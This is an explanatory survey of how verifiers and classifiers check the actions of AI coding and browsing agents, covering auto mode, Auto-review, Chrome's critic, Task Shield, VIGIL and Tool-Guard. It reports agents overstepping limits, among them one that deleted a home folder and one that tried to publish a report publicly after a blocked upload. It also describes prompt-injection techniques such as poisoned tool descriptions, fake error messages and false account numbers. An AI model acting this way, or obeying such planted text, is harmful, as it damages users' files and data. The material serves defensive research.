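Both of Auto-review's layers are optional. In OpenAI's documentation, the user is the default reviewer, and a full-access mode removes the sandbox. In July 2026, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux explained a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026). This happened most often when users had turned on full access and were running neither the sandbox nor Auto-review. The model tried to change the system variable that holds the home folder's location so that it pointed to a temporary folder,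 but deleted the home folder by mistake. No attacker was involved, and the sandbox or Auto-review might have prevented the deletion.

OpenAI combines Auto-review with fixed rules when its own staff use Codex. It requires the sandbox, so employees can't select full access (*Running Codex safely at OpenAI*, OpenAI, 2026). Command rules let the agent view pull requests outside the sandbox without asking, and can block commands the company considers dangerous or require approval for them. A network policy allows expected sites, blocks listed ones such as pastebin.com, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Auto-review then handles the requests these rules leave undecided, so it doesn't have to review the same routine ones every day.

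### After a refusal

If every false positive ended the session, a false positive rate of 0.4% would wrongly end about 55% of sessions that send 200 harmless requests to the classifier. Both products therefore let the agent continue after a refusal.

In auto mode, the refusal goes back to the agent as the result of its tool call, with an instruction to find a safer path and not to work around the block. As of May 2026, OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar message for Codex. The agent receives the reviewer's reasoning and must not pursue the same outcome by indirect means. It can continue with a materially safer alternative, or stop and ask the user. Trębacz and colleagues found that Codex reached an acceptable solution after more than half of the denials it received.

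A full explanation of why a request was blocked helps an honest agent correct its plan, but a hijacked agent can use it to learn what to disguise next time. Auto mode now usually returns only the name of the rule that matched, such as "Data Exfiltration".

The retry needs its own check because agents that meet an obstacle sometimes try something worse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the second attempt and asked the user what to do.

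Repeated attempts also give a dangerous request more chances to get past the classifier, so their number needs a limit. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one of three would succeed 43% of the time. The classifier would probably classify similar commands the same way, which would lower that figure, but an agent that learned from each refusal could raise it.

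After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode requires the user to approve actions by hand. The limit of 20 catches an agent that mixes blocked requests with harmless ones and never reaches 3 in a row. Codex ends the agent's current turn after 3 denials in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews. If attempts are again assumed to be independent, an agent with 20 tries and a 17% chance of success on each would almost certainly succeed at least once, so the larger limits do more to stop endless loops than determined attacks.

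A run with no user present has nobody to hand over to. In March, Anthropic ended such a run when it reached a limit. By November, according to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code instead refused the action and the agent kept working. That suits a long overnight job with a few false positives, but it removes the cap on attempts in runs that nobody is watching. Claude Code can call a program of the developer's choosing at each denial, so a team running agents unattended could use one to count denials and stop the run.

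Verifiers also sometimes fail to return a verdict. Auto mode then blocks the action, which is the safe choice. When the check runs on Anthropic's servers, auto mode can also end the turn after ten consecutive missing verdicts. Codex reports timeouts separately from denials and tells the agent that a timeout doesn't prove the action unsafe. This is useful because an agent that treated every network fault as a refusal would abandon good plans.

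Users can overrule some refusals. In auto mode, the user has to name the action and whatever makes it dangerous, so "you can force-push" doesn't lift the refusal unless it names the branch. To get past a hard rule, users have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. In Codex, the user can pick one denied action and approve one retry. The reviewer still checks the retry and reads the approval, but can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users authorise that kind of action.

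### How well people review

Refusals and forced prompts both eventually lead to a person. A high approval rate alone is weak evidence against treating that person as the most reliable stage. By August 2026, Claude Code users were approving 97% of permission prompts, but a careful reviewer should approve nearly every request when nearly all are harmless. OpenAI's reviewer approves 99% of what it receives. Testing whether people are paying attention requires showing them a dangerous request.

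Anthropic did this with 1,053 professional testers, whom it hired through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it had no effect, because only the displayed text had changed.

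The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed level.

Chance cannot explain differences this large, but the study's design makes it hard to say how far they apply elsewhere. The testers were not working on their own code and would have lost nothing if a database were deleted, so they were probably less careful than an owner would be. They also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic doesn't say whether it assigned the position of the dangerous prompt at random, so testers who clicked quickly may simply have got through more prompts before they met it. It also gives no false positive rate from this study for either side, and a verifier can catch more dangerous requests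 by blocking more requests of every kind.

Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It sells Claude Code, and it published the study in the announcement that made auto mode the default. In the same announcement, it promotes longer autonomous sessions and says that business customers using auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests. This doesn't make the numbers false, but Anthropic chose the commands and the comparison, and an independent team using different commands might find a smaller gap.

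The study is also a rare case of a developer publishing results for two verifiers on the same items. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that people approved, and people stopped 6 that auto mode allowed. It follows that both stopped 137 and both missed 110. If either could block a command, those 110 would still have gone through, a miss rate of 10.4%, compared with 11.0% for auto mode alone. The combined rate would have been about 9.5% if the two had failed independently, but people stopped only 5.2% of the commands that auto mode missed, compared with 14.6% of those it caught.

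If the person could release what the classifier had blocked, and both behaved as they did in this study, the pair would have stopped far fewer commands, only the 137 (13%) that both objected to. A user whom auto mode calls in after three blocks is in roughly that position, since approving the action lets it run and switches auto mode back on. Knowing that a classifier has just refused several requests gives the user at least one advantage over the testers, but no published figure shows how much difference it makes.

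Anthropic also reports evidence from real use in May and June 2026. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions. Users chose their own mode, so people doing riskier work may have chosen to keep manual approval, and selecting flagged sessions can distort the comparison further. The result fits the controlled study but is weaker evidence than the size of the difference suggests.

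*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31, including a few of the same reports, the prompt told the user too little. For instance, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the command runs whatever the script contains. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites earlier research in which users often did not understand permission prompts and paid less attention as warnings repeated.

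*Shall We Approve?* (2026) proposes showing the reviewer what a command does. Its system, Caper, first runs the command in a sandboxed copy of the environment. An approver then compares the observed effects with the task. If the approver blocks the command, Caper restores the earlier state and gives the agent a reason. A reviewer of "python3 setup.py" would see a list of the files it deleted. The approach works better for changes to files than for messages to the outside world.

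A pipeline can also ask the person less often and about more important actions. In Anthropic's configuration, a developer can require a prompt before every push to the shared server while auto mode handles the rest. Fewer prompts should keep people closer to their early-session performance, but even early in a session, people in the study missed about five in six dangerous commands. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work, compared with 3% of permission prompts. The 39% shows that people read plans, but it doesn't measure attention to danger, because a user may reject a plan for other reasons, such as ugly code.

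Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The study doesn't contradict that advice, because its testers were clicking through a stranger's project. Neither company has measured how often engineers would catch a dangerous command on a system they are responsible for, if the screen showed the command's effects and they had no other prompts that day.

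## Deciding what each verifier is allowed to read

A verifier that sees only the command "python3 setup.py" has too little information to judge it. Showing the verifier the script would help, but if an attacker wrote the script, a language model used as a verifier can mistake the text for instructions, just as the agent can. Any information a developer adds to a verifier's view may help it judge a request, but may also give an attacker a way to influence the verdict.

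Showing a verifier too little causes other errors. A verifier given only a payment to account 4471 can't determine whether the user typed that number, the agent found it in a genuine invoice, or a stranger sent it in an email.

### What auto mode leaves out

The classifier in Anthropic's auto mode reads the user's messages and the agent's tool requests, but not tool results. Anthropic also strips out the agent's prose and the descriptions the agent attaches to tool calls. For example, if the user writes "clean up the PR" and the agent then asks to force-push, the classifier receives only the user's message and the bare command.

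Anthropic removes tool results from the classifier's input because hostile text enters through them. It removes the agent's prose because agents are good at justifying their actions. An agent about to delete a server might write that the user implicitly approved this earlier, or that the server definitely belongs to the agent. A classifier that read this might accept it, whether the agent was hijacked, mistaken or just eager to finish.

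If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier can still judge what the script does, because the script's text is in an earlier tool request. It can't do that for a script that was already on the disk, because the contents would appear only in a tool result, which the classifier doesn't read. A default rule that blocks running code cloned from outside repositories covers part of this gap.

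The restricted view also hides where a value came from. Suppose the user asks the agent to cancel a job, and the agent queries the computing cluster and then tries to cancel job abc123. The classifier receives the query but not the result, so it can't determine whether abc123 was in the result or the agent made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation in exchange for resistance to injection.

Anthropic also tried adding the agent's messages and the tool results, which made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. Anthropic thinks a shorter transcript is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing to affect the decision. Showing the classifier only the tool requests gave the lowest miss rate, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. Without the user's messages, the classifier can't tell whether the user ordered a force-push or the agent thought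 of it.

Anthropic gives no figures for this comparison. It also reports adding the prose and the tool results as a single change, so either could have made the results worse. The test measured overeagerness, so it provides little evidence about injection, which is the main reason for hiding tool results.

*PlanGuard* (2026) makes the opposite choice and lets a second model read the agent's reasoning. First, a planner reads only the user's instruction and the list of tools, and writes down the actions it expects. When the arguments in the agent's request differ from the plan, the second model decides whether the difference is harmless formatting or a change of purpose. The agent's reasoning may explain why a date looks different, but a hijacked agent has just read the attacker's text and could explain a new bank account just as plausibly.

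A separate monitor can still read the agent's reasoning, which is hidden from the classifier, for signs of bad intent. Anthropic regards the two checks as complementary, because the monitor might catch an agent whose actions look innocent but whose reasoning reveals bad intent, while the classifier might catch one that conceals its reasons but requests an action that a block rule forbids.

Stripping tool results doesn't remove all text written by third parties. If a user pastes an email into the prompt, the email becomes part of a user message. An agent can also copy text from a web page into a file or a command, where the classifier reads it. These routes are more limited because the attacker needs the user or the agent to copy the text, but developers still shouldn't assume the classifier's input is safe.

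### Chrome's User Alignment Critic

Google restricts its verifier's view in a similar way for the agent in its Chrome browser, which clicks and types on websites for the user (Parker, 2025, *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*). A planning model reads the page and proposes an action, such as adding a T-shirt to a shopping cart. A separate model built with Gemini, the User Alignment Critic, then decides whether the action serves the user's stated goal. The critic receives only metadata about the proposed action and no unfiltered web content, so text on a page cannot reach it directly.

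If the critic vetoes the action, the browser doesn't carry it out. The critic gives the planner feedback, and the planner revises its plan. After repeated failures, the planner can return control to the user. As Parker describes it, this handover depends on the planner, the component an injection is most likely to have compromised. A limit enforced by the browser, like auto mode's limit of three blocks in a row, would apply even if the planner were compromised.

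How well this works depends on what counts as metadata, and Parker doesn't list the fields. Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, point out that a website's owner writes the labels on its buttons, including labels that normally only screen readers and agents read. An attacker can therefore label a button "Continue to checkout" when it submits a money transfer, and a verifier that trusts the label lets the attacker describe the action. Irshad and colleagues recommend that the verifier read the address the form will be sent to and the values in its fields. An attacker who owns the page can choose that address too, but can't disguise it, because the browser will send the form there. Irshad and colleagues didn't test Chrome's critic, which may already read the address and values.

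Public evidence on the critic is limited. Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*, repeats the metadata-only design for Chrome's auto browse feature eight months later. Parker says that Google's engineers use automated attacks to measure a success rate after each change, but neither post reports that rate or how often the critic vetoes a harmless action. Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes a test environment with thousands of simulated websites, where engineers can plant injections in text, images or hidden labels at any step of a task. This is a sensible way to test such a system, but describing the environment doesn't show how well the critic works.

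An outside study, *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (2026), compares seven agentic browsers, including Chrome with Gemini. It examines which websites' content an agent can reach and doesn't measure the critic either, so for now the case for the critic rests on its design.

### Checking what the agent reads

A verifier that never reads web pages can't warn the agent about them, so both companies add a check on incoming text. The companies respond differently when this check finds something.

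Auto mode's probe only adds a warning to a suspicious tool result, so a false alarm does little harm because the content still reaches the agent. But the warning works only if the agent heeds it, and the agent is the model under attack.

Chrome checks every page the agent sees with a classifier that runs in parallel with the planning model, which should save time. If the classifier labels a page as deliberately targeting the model, it blocks actions based on that content. This protects the user even when the planner has accepted the injected instructions, but a false alarm interrupts an ordinary task. Parker says the classifier can't flag everything that might influence the model, and gives no error rates.

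Anthropic argues that the probe and the action classifier strengthen each other because an attack has to get past both. The argument is plausible, but the obvious test of it could not have shown much benefit. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, to run 72 injection scenarios ten times each against three Claude models. No attack succeeded in auto mode. But without auto mode's safeguards, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was already only 0.09%, or about two successes in 2,160 attempts, so one would expect roughly zero successes even if auto mode had added nothing.

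### Passing on only the needed fields

Detecting hostile text is hard, so another approach is to pass on less text. If the agent needs a colleague's email address, a contacts tool may also return the phone number, street address, description and comments, any of which could contain an instruction. In *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026) use a language model to discard everything but the email address.

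Before the tool runs, the model specifies what data it expects, what format the data should have, and what logical limits apply. An age, for instance, should be a number between 0 and 120. When the result arrives, the model extracts only the data that fits this description, and the agent never receives the rest.

This doesn't help when the agent needs a long text, such as an email to summarise, because the injection may be in the part the agent needs. Yu and colleagues therefore show such text to the model separately and check whether it tries to call a tool. If it does, they reject the text or have the model remove the passage that triggered the call.

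They tested this in AgentDojo with three agent models. The table shows the share of 97 ordinary tasks that each agent completed when it was not under attack, and the success rate of the strongest attack, which is disguised as an important message.

| Agent model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, parsing only | Tasks completed, parsing and tool-call check | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, parsing and tool-call check |
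|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.9% | 54.6% | 48.5% | 26.5% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.5% | 38.1% | 28.9% | 22.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 83.5% | 63.9% | 45.4% | 29.8% | 0.1% |

The attacks almost disappear, but so does a lot of the agents' work. Qwen3 completed 81 tasks without the defence and 44 with it. Yu and colleagues found that it often mistook normal data for a trigger and deleted information the task needed. For comparison, simply withholding tools that the task didn't seem to need left Qwen3 with 72.2% of tasks completed and a 7.9% attack success rate. For many applications that may be the better bargain. (The averages that Yu and colleagues headline look lower still, partly because they include a condition with no attack, where the success rate is zero by definition.)

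The parser that enforces the format is also a language model reading the attacker's text. Ordinary code could check that a date is a date, and it wouldn't follow instructions planted in the text. But a correctly formatted value can still be false. Yu and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to pay Doctor John, and a planted sentence that gives the attacker's email address as the doctor's. The address is valid, so it passes the format check, and the agent sends the payment to the attacker using the tool the user intended.

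### What falls between the two views

Checks on incoming text run before the agent writes its request, or while the agent plans it. Checks on requests can't read the text that influenced those requests.

| Check | What it reads | What it misses | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode's probe | Tool results | The request the agent makes next | Add a warning |
| Auto mode's classifier | User messages and tool requests | Tool results and the agent's prose | Block the request |
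| Chrome's page classifier | Each page the agent sees | The action the planner is still choosing | Prevent actions based on the page |
| Chrome's critic | The user's goal and metadata about the action | Unfiltered page content | Veto the action |

Many attacks leave evidence in the email, the agent's request, or both. An order to upload the salary file looks suspicious in an email, and so does the upload request. The false notice that a company's account number has changed is harder to detect. The email makes a plausible statement without giving any orders, and the request just puts a number in the draft reply the user asked for. The warning sign is that the number came from a stranger's email and disagrees with the company's records, and a verifier needs some information from both the email and the request to notice that.

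*AgentWatcher* (2026) uses one monitor and shows it only part of the agent's context. It first identifies the passages that caused the proposed action. A language model then reads those passages along with the user's task, the action and a set of rules, and decides whether the passages contain injected instructions. Reading less context takes less compute and should make an injection easier to spot.

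This approach gives up the protection that auto mode's classifier gets from never seeing tool results. If the first step works, it sends the monitor exactly the text that the attacker wrote. The monitor also checks whether that text contains an instruction, so a false statement like the one about Doctor John might still pass.

### Facts an attacker cannot write

In 2026 Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions to find ones that auto mode's classifier would miss. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about the environment it protects. Anthropic's earlier comparison of views seems to suggest instead that a classifier should know as little as possible beyond the user's messages and the agent's requests.

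The classifier's input now includes whether the destination of a code upload is public, private or trusted. The same command that routinely sends company code to the team's own repository would leak it if the destination were public. Before a command that could discard unsaved changes, the classifier also receives the repository's current status, which shows what would be lost. Anthropic also added rules about which kinds of confidential data may go where.

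Apollo then tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had never had access to. It caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Over the shared and held-out attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The held-out test is good evidence that Anthropic hadn't merely patched the examples it was shown. But it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the new facts and how much from the new rules, and Anthropic doesn't report how the change affected false positives on ordinary work.

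This is consistent with the earlier comparison if one distinguishes adding context from adding untrusted context. An attacker could write a file in the repository that claims the repository is private. If the software around the agent gets this information from the service that hosts the repository instead, an attacker who controls only the file can't change it. The service's answer is also one of a few fixed values, so it can't include text written to persuade the verifier.

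Even a trusted source can pass on text from someone untrusted. The version control program Git normally lists file names in its status report, and whoever contributed a file chose its name. A long file name could contain a message to the classifier. If the classifier needs to know only that 14 files have unsaved changes, the software can pass on the number and leave out the names.

The same method could recover some of the provenance that auto mode loses. Software could search earlier tool results for "abc123" and report that the string appeared in the cluster's list of jobs, or nowhere. The classifier would learn where the value came from without reading the text around it. In the invoice attack, a verifier would learn that the account number appears only in an email from outside the company, which is the information it needs. Exact matching would fail whenever the agent reformatted or calculated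 a value, and a match wouldn't show that the source was trustworthy.

Extra context can do harm even when nobody is attacking. Yu and colleagues also tried giving their parser the whole conversation instead of one tool result. With Qwen3, this raised the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 62 to 70 out of 97. With Llama 3.1, the number fell from 37 to 25. Yu and colleagues think the weaker model got confused by irrelevant material. A developer who changes a verifier's model should therefore retest what the verifier is allowed to read.

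### When one agent delegates to another

Auto mode's classifier must distinguish the user's words from other text, and delegation makes this harder. Suppose the user says "clean up the PR", and the main agent tells a subagent to force-push the branch. The main agent's instruction appears in the subagent's transcript as the user message. A classifier given only that transcript would have no reason to block the force-push, because the user appears to have ordered it.

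Anthropic has the classifier check a task when the main agent delegates it, because the classifier can still see then, for example, that the user asked for a clean-up and the agent chose to force-push. A second check, when the subagent returns its results, is for a subagent that starts with a harmless task and reads a hostile web page halfway through. This check covers the subagent's full history of actions, where a series of steps can look worse together than each did alone. It can only add a warning, so a false alarm doesn't destroy useful work. But the warning helps only if the main agent takes it seriously, and it can't undo what the subagent has already done.

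According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a main agent in auto mode overrides a subagent's permission mode, so developers can't rely on the subagent's own setting to add protection. A team that wants a person to approve every action of one risky subagent needs another mechanism, such as a rule that forces an approval prompt.

Systems with many agents must also verify who sent each message. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, built a six-agent system for analysing financial documents and attacked it in 14 ways, 50 times each. One of their defences attaches a cryptographic signature to every message between agents, along with a record of the message's author, its task, and the agents that contributed earlier. The receiving agent quarantines any message without a valid signature.

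Paul and Nandy report that signing cut the success rate of attacks through these messages from 31% to 2.8%. The success rate of attacks through tool results stayed at 43%, as one would expect, because a signature proves only that the retrieval agent sent a message. If that agent has read a poisoned document, it will sign the poisoned summary too. Checking messages for instructions, length and structure wherever they entered or left an agent reduced the success rate of attacks through tool results to 9.5%.

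The 2.8% average is hard to explain. Paul and Nandy tested four kinds of attack on messages and say that signing prevents three of them. In the fourth, an agent writes replies so long that they push the receiver's instructions out of its context. This attack succeeded 28% of the time, and signing has no obvious effect on it. If it had kept succeeding at that rate once messages were signed, the average would still have been 7% even if the other three had failed completely. They also used a fixed set of attacks, and their agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3, all well out of date by 2026.

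The record attached to each message may be more useful to a verifier than the signature. It could show that the user wrote "clean up the PR" and that the main agent added the force-push, information that a classifier watching the subagent lacks. The signature would then prevent a hijacked agent from passing off its own instruction as the user's. For that to work, software that no agent controls must sign the user's words, since an agent that could sign on the user's behalf could authorise anything.

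## Judging whether a request serves the user's task

Three published frameworks use much the same test to compare a request with the user's own words. The verifier allows the request if it contributes to what the user asked for and blocks it otherwise. The wording of the text that prompted the request isn't supposed to matter.

A verifier that checks whether a request serves the user's task doesn't have to recognise hostile text, and it can also catch requests that look harmless. *The Task Shield* (Jia, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks how to prepare one dish on a menu, where a line in the footer tells the agent to add instructions and costs for every other dish. A filter for dangerous content would not flag that line, but the agent would do work the user didn't want.

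### Task Shield

Jia and colleagues presented Task Shield at the computational linguistics conference ACL in July 2025. Task Shield uses a language model to check each message in the agent's loop for task instructions, meaning actionable directives. These may come from the user, the agent's own plans and tool calls, or a tool result.

An instruction $e$ contributes to a user instruction $t$ if it helps achieve $t$'s goal, given the conversation so far. It is aligned if it contributes to at least one instruction in $T_u$, the set of everything the user has asked for. A conversation is aligned if all of the agent's instructions are aligned. A conversation can therefore remain aligned when a tool result contains a misaligned instruction, as long as the agent doesn't adopt it.

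Task Shield enforces this in four steps:

1. A model extracts every directive from the message, including implicit and nested ones, and rewrites questions as instructions. Directives from the user go straight into $T_u$.
2. For a directive from the agent or a tool, the model compares it with each user instruction and gives a score $s(e,t)$ between 0 and 1. A direct contribution scores 1, a useful intermediate step scores something in between, and an irrelevant directive scores 0.
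3. The software adds up the scores, $S(e) = \sum_{t \in T_u} s(e,t)$, and treats the directive as misaligned only if $S(e) = 0$.
4. If it is misaligned, the agent receives feedback that names the directive, warns against following it and repeats the user's tasks.

The software doesn't run a misaligned tool call, and the agent gets several rounds to find a better one. A misaligned tool result still reaches the agent in full, with feedback attached. If the agent ignores the feedback, the check on tool calls has to catch any misaligned call that results.

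Jia and colleagues first asked the model for a yes or no, but it sometimes rejected legitimate preparatory steps. Under the graded rule, a score of 0.1 against a single user task is enough to pass. Raising the threshold alone isn't a good way to make the check stricter, because the scores are added across tasks. A weakly related request would then pass more easily for a user with ten tasks than for a user with one. Using the highest single score instead of the sum would avoid this.

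In AgentDojo, with the same model as agent and shield, the results against the attack that poses as an important message were:

| Agent model | Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 69.1% | 50.1% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4o | Task Shield | 73.2% | 69.8% | 2.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | None | 68.0% | 49.9% | 27.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Task Shield | 68.0% | 54.5% | 2.2% |

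These are good results, especially because the defence didn't reduce benign utility, but they come from one run per task, on models released in May and July 2024, against static attacks. With GPT-4o, the attack success rate was 0.4% in the office tasks but 6.3% in the banking tasks, perhaps because banking users often need the same payment tool that the attacker wants.

Jia and colleagues also tested the two checks separately on AgentDojo's Slack tasks with GPT-4o-mini. Without a defence, 57.1% of attacks succeeded. Checking only tool results reduced this to 4.8%, checking only tool calls to 7.6%, and checking both to 1.0%. The median conversation took 6.2 seconds with no defence, 18.8 with the check on tool results and 62.6 with the full system. They suggest using only the check on tool results when resources are limited. That is reasonable if injection is the only concern, but this check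 doesn't prevent overeager actions.

A model weaker than the agent can do the checking. Using GPT-3.5-turbo as the shield for a GPT-4o agent cut the attack success rate on the Slack tasks from 92.4% to 4.8%.

### An unrelated request and a wrong account number

For the email assistant, $T_u$ contains two instructions, to summarise today's unread mail and to draft a reply to each message. The assistant's request to list the mail clearly serves the first instruction, so it runs. In the fifth message, Task Shield finds a directive to send the salary file to an outside address. This directive serves neither instruction and should score 0 against both, so the assistant receives the message with a warning. If the assistant still tries to send the file, that request should also score 0, and the file is not sent.

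It is less clear whether the request to open the file serves the user's task. The user wanted a reply to every message, and a model might treat the file as necessary for replying to the fifth. Any score above 0 would let the salaries into the assistant's context.

The invoice attack uses a false notice that the company's account number has changed. The notice contains no directive, so Task Shield may extract nothing from it. The assistant then asks to save a draft reply that gives the customer the attacker's account number.

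Task Shield's model is instructed to score a call 0 if its arguments are inconsistent with the user's task. In one of Jia and colleagues' examples, this catches an agent that emails Bob when the user said Alice. But the user in the email example never mentioned an account number, so the draft with the false number is consistent with everything the user said. It is also exactly the kind of reply the user wanted, so it should score 1. The instructions also include a warning that information from tools may not be trustworthy. But if the genuine number came from an email too, a model that rejected the false number for that reason would also have to reject the genuine one.

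Zhang, Bertran and colleagues argue in *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) that relevance to a task is the wrong basis for trusting a source. In their main example, a user asks an agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and to take the refund amount from the platform's order record, which authorises $899.99. The buyer's evidence includes a claim for $1,074.99. The evidence is relevant, and the agent has to read it, but the buyer isn't entitled to set the refund amount.

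They built 90 cases of this kind and tested five models with seven defences. The defences did not include the three frameworks discussed here. A defence that restricts tool calls by policy barely helped, lowering the share of attacks that succeeded from 17.0% to 15.4%. With a defence that detects and removes injections, 2.4% of attacks succeeded when the text stated the attacker's goal outright, but 12.1% succeeded when it made a false claim about the current state of affairs, such as "The authorized refund total is $1,074.99".

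Task Shield would probably have similar trouble with false claims, since it checks tool results for directives and tool calls for relevance. The cases suggest a remedy, because in each one the user specifies which source settles the disputed point. If the email user had added "take payment details only from our own records", the verifier could compare the account number with those records. Most users won't think to add that, so the developer would have to write such rules for payments and other risky values.

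### VIGIL's candidates and its verifier

Task Shield judges whichever request the agent has chosen. VIGIL makes the agent propose several possible actions and commits to one only after checking them. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, designed it for attackers who control a tool, such as a dishonest third-party provider. This attacker writes the description that the agent reads when choosing a tool, as well as the results and error messages that come back. VIGIL has five parts:

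1. The intent anchor reads only the user's query. It writes an outline of the steps and a set of fixed constraints, including what kinds of operation each step may use.
2. The sanitiser rewrites tool descriptions and feedback, keeping the facts and removing commands.
3. The reasoner proposes candidate actions for the current step without running them. It labels each with its type of operation and the source of its inputs.
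4. The verifier checks whether a candidate obeys the constraints, then whether it is a necessary step towards what the user wants. If several candidates pass, it prefers the simplest one with the fewest side effects.
5. A memory stores approved sequences for reuse. When a candidate fails, the reasoner goes back and tries another.

For a travel booking, the anchor might permit payments only to merchants. A candidate that transfers money to a private person would fail the first check, while a search on Expedia would go on to the second.

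Lin and colleagues tested VIGIL on SIREN, a benchmark with 959 attacks through tools. They built SIREN by expanding AgentDojo to 496 tools, many with overlapping functions, and adding random failures. The success rates below are for Qwen3-max.

| Attack | Cases | What the attacker writes | No defence | VIGIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit directive | 174 | A description that orders the agent to use certain values | 88.5% | 16.1% |
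| Dependency trap | 184 | A description that makes a harmful tool a required step | 71.2% | 1.1% |
| Feature inducement | 179 | A description that advertises a harmful tool as a better choice | 65.4% | 24.0% |
| Runtime hijacking | 272 | A result that reports an emergency and orders a remedy | 75.4% | 0.0% |
| Error hijacking | 150 | A false error that demands different arguments | 67.3% | 3.3% |
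| All | 959 | | 73.8% | 8.1% |

Feature inducement accounts for 43 of the 78 attacks that got past VIGIL. For example, one of the benchmark's tools, "express_bill_pay", is described as reading and paying a bill in a single step, but it also secretly sends the attacker an extra 5%. A request to pay the user's bill with this tool serves the user's task, but the theft is in the tool's code, which the verifier doesn't read. VIGIL's instructions treat words like "smart" and "enhanced" in a tool's name as warning signs, but an attacker can easily choose a plainer name.

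With Gemini 2.5 Pro, VIGIL reduced the overall attack success rate from 58.9% to 12.0%. On 949 ordinary AgentDojo injections, it reduced the rate from 38.9% to 0.3% with Qwen3-max and from 16.7% to 0.2% with Gemini.

The drop in benign utility depended heavily on the model. Utility fell from 79.6% to 74.5% with Qwen3-max, but from 65.3% to 40.8% with Gemini, a loss of more than a third. Lin and colleagues call this a moderate trade-off and attribute it to a conservative verifier. Simply withholding tools that seemed irrelevant left the Gemini agent's utility higher, at 49.0%.

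Lin and colleagues also say in their abstract that VIGIL more than doubles utility under attack compared with static defences, which fix the agent's tools or plan in advance. This is true with Qwen3-max, where the agent completed the user's task and resisted the attack in 27.5% of cases, compared with 11.7% for the best static defence. With Gemini the figures were 18.5% and 10.7%, which is less than double. Even with Qwen3-max, an agent using VIGIL usually doesn't complete the user's task when attacked through its tools.

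The researchers also removed one part at a time, with these results on the tool attacks:

| Version | Attack success rate | User's task completed and attack resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Full VIGIL | 8.1% | 27.5% |
| Without the intent anchor | 15.3% | 21.6% |
| Without the sanitiser | 24.2% | 18.6% |
| Without the reasoner | 8.5% | 9.1% |
| Without the verifier | 45.1% | 13.8% |

VIGIL's verifier matters most for security, but removing the sanitiser still triples the attack success rate. The sanitiser's instructions are to delete any sentence that contains a command, a claim of urgency, a suggested value or a phrase like "Step 1". VIGIL therefore relies partly on how hostile text is worded, although its verifier does not.

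The reasoner hardly affects security, but without it the agent completes only a third as many tasks under attack. An agent that has considered several actions can continue after a refusal. Task Shield's reminder of the user's tasks also seems to help the agent continue. When Jia and colleagues removed the reminder on the Slack tasks, benign utility fell from 66.7% to 52.4%, or three fewer tasks out of 21.

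### Tool-Guard and the tool nobody calls

In SIREN's worked examples, the agent calls the attacker's tool or a tool with a tampered description. *Think Twice Before You Act* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack that can work even if the agent never calls the tampered tool. For example, an attacker adds a line to the description of a minor tool, such as one for checking a balance, saying that a security protocol requires a transfer of $100 to a certain account first. Because the descriptions of all available tools are in the agent's context from the start, the agent may make the transfer with the genuine payment tool even if it never checks the balance. Shi and colleagues call this cross-tool description poisoning.

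Neither Task Shield's evaluation nor SIREN's examples cover this attack. Task Shield checks the instructions in messages and tool results, so it wouldn't examine the tampered description, though it might still block the transfer as irrelevant to the user's task.

Tool-Guard, the defence that Shi and colleagues propose, tries to separate the tampered description from the tool it is meant to misuse:

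1. It divides the tools into an "influenced" list, which starts empty, and a list of all the others.
2. It asks the agent's model for the next action twice, showing it only one list each time. The model can answer that no tool on the list is suitable. If both answers contain a usable action, the software picks one.
3. An alignment check asks whether the chosen tool fits the user's task and the steps approved so far.
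4. A suspicion check asks whether the arguments come from the user's request or from earlier tool results.
5. If either check fails, the software doesn't run the call. It moves the tool to the influenced list and asks again, allowing at most three attempts for the same call.

Suppose the agent proposes the $100 transfer and a check rejects it. The payment tool moves to the influenced list, and the balance tool's description is then left out of the model's context when it considers a payment. Nothing prompts the model to propose the attacker's transfer, but it can still make a payment the user asked for. Blocking the payment tool altogether would have prevented the user's payment as well as the attacker's transfer.

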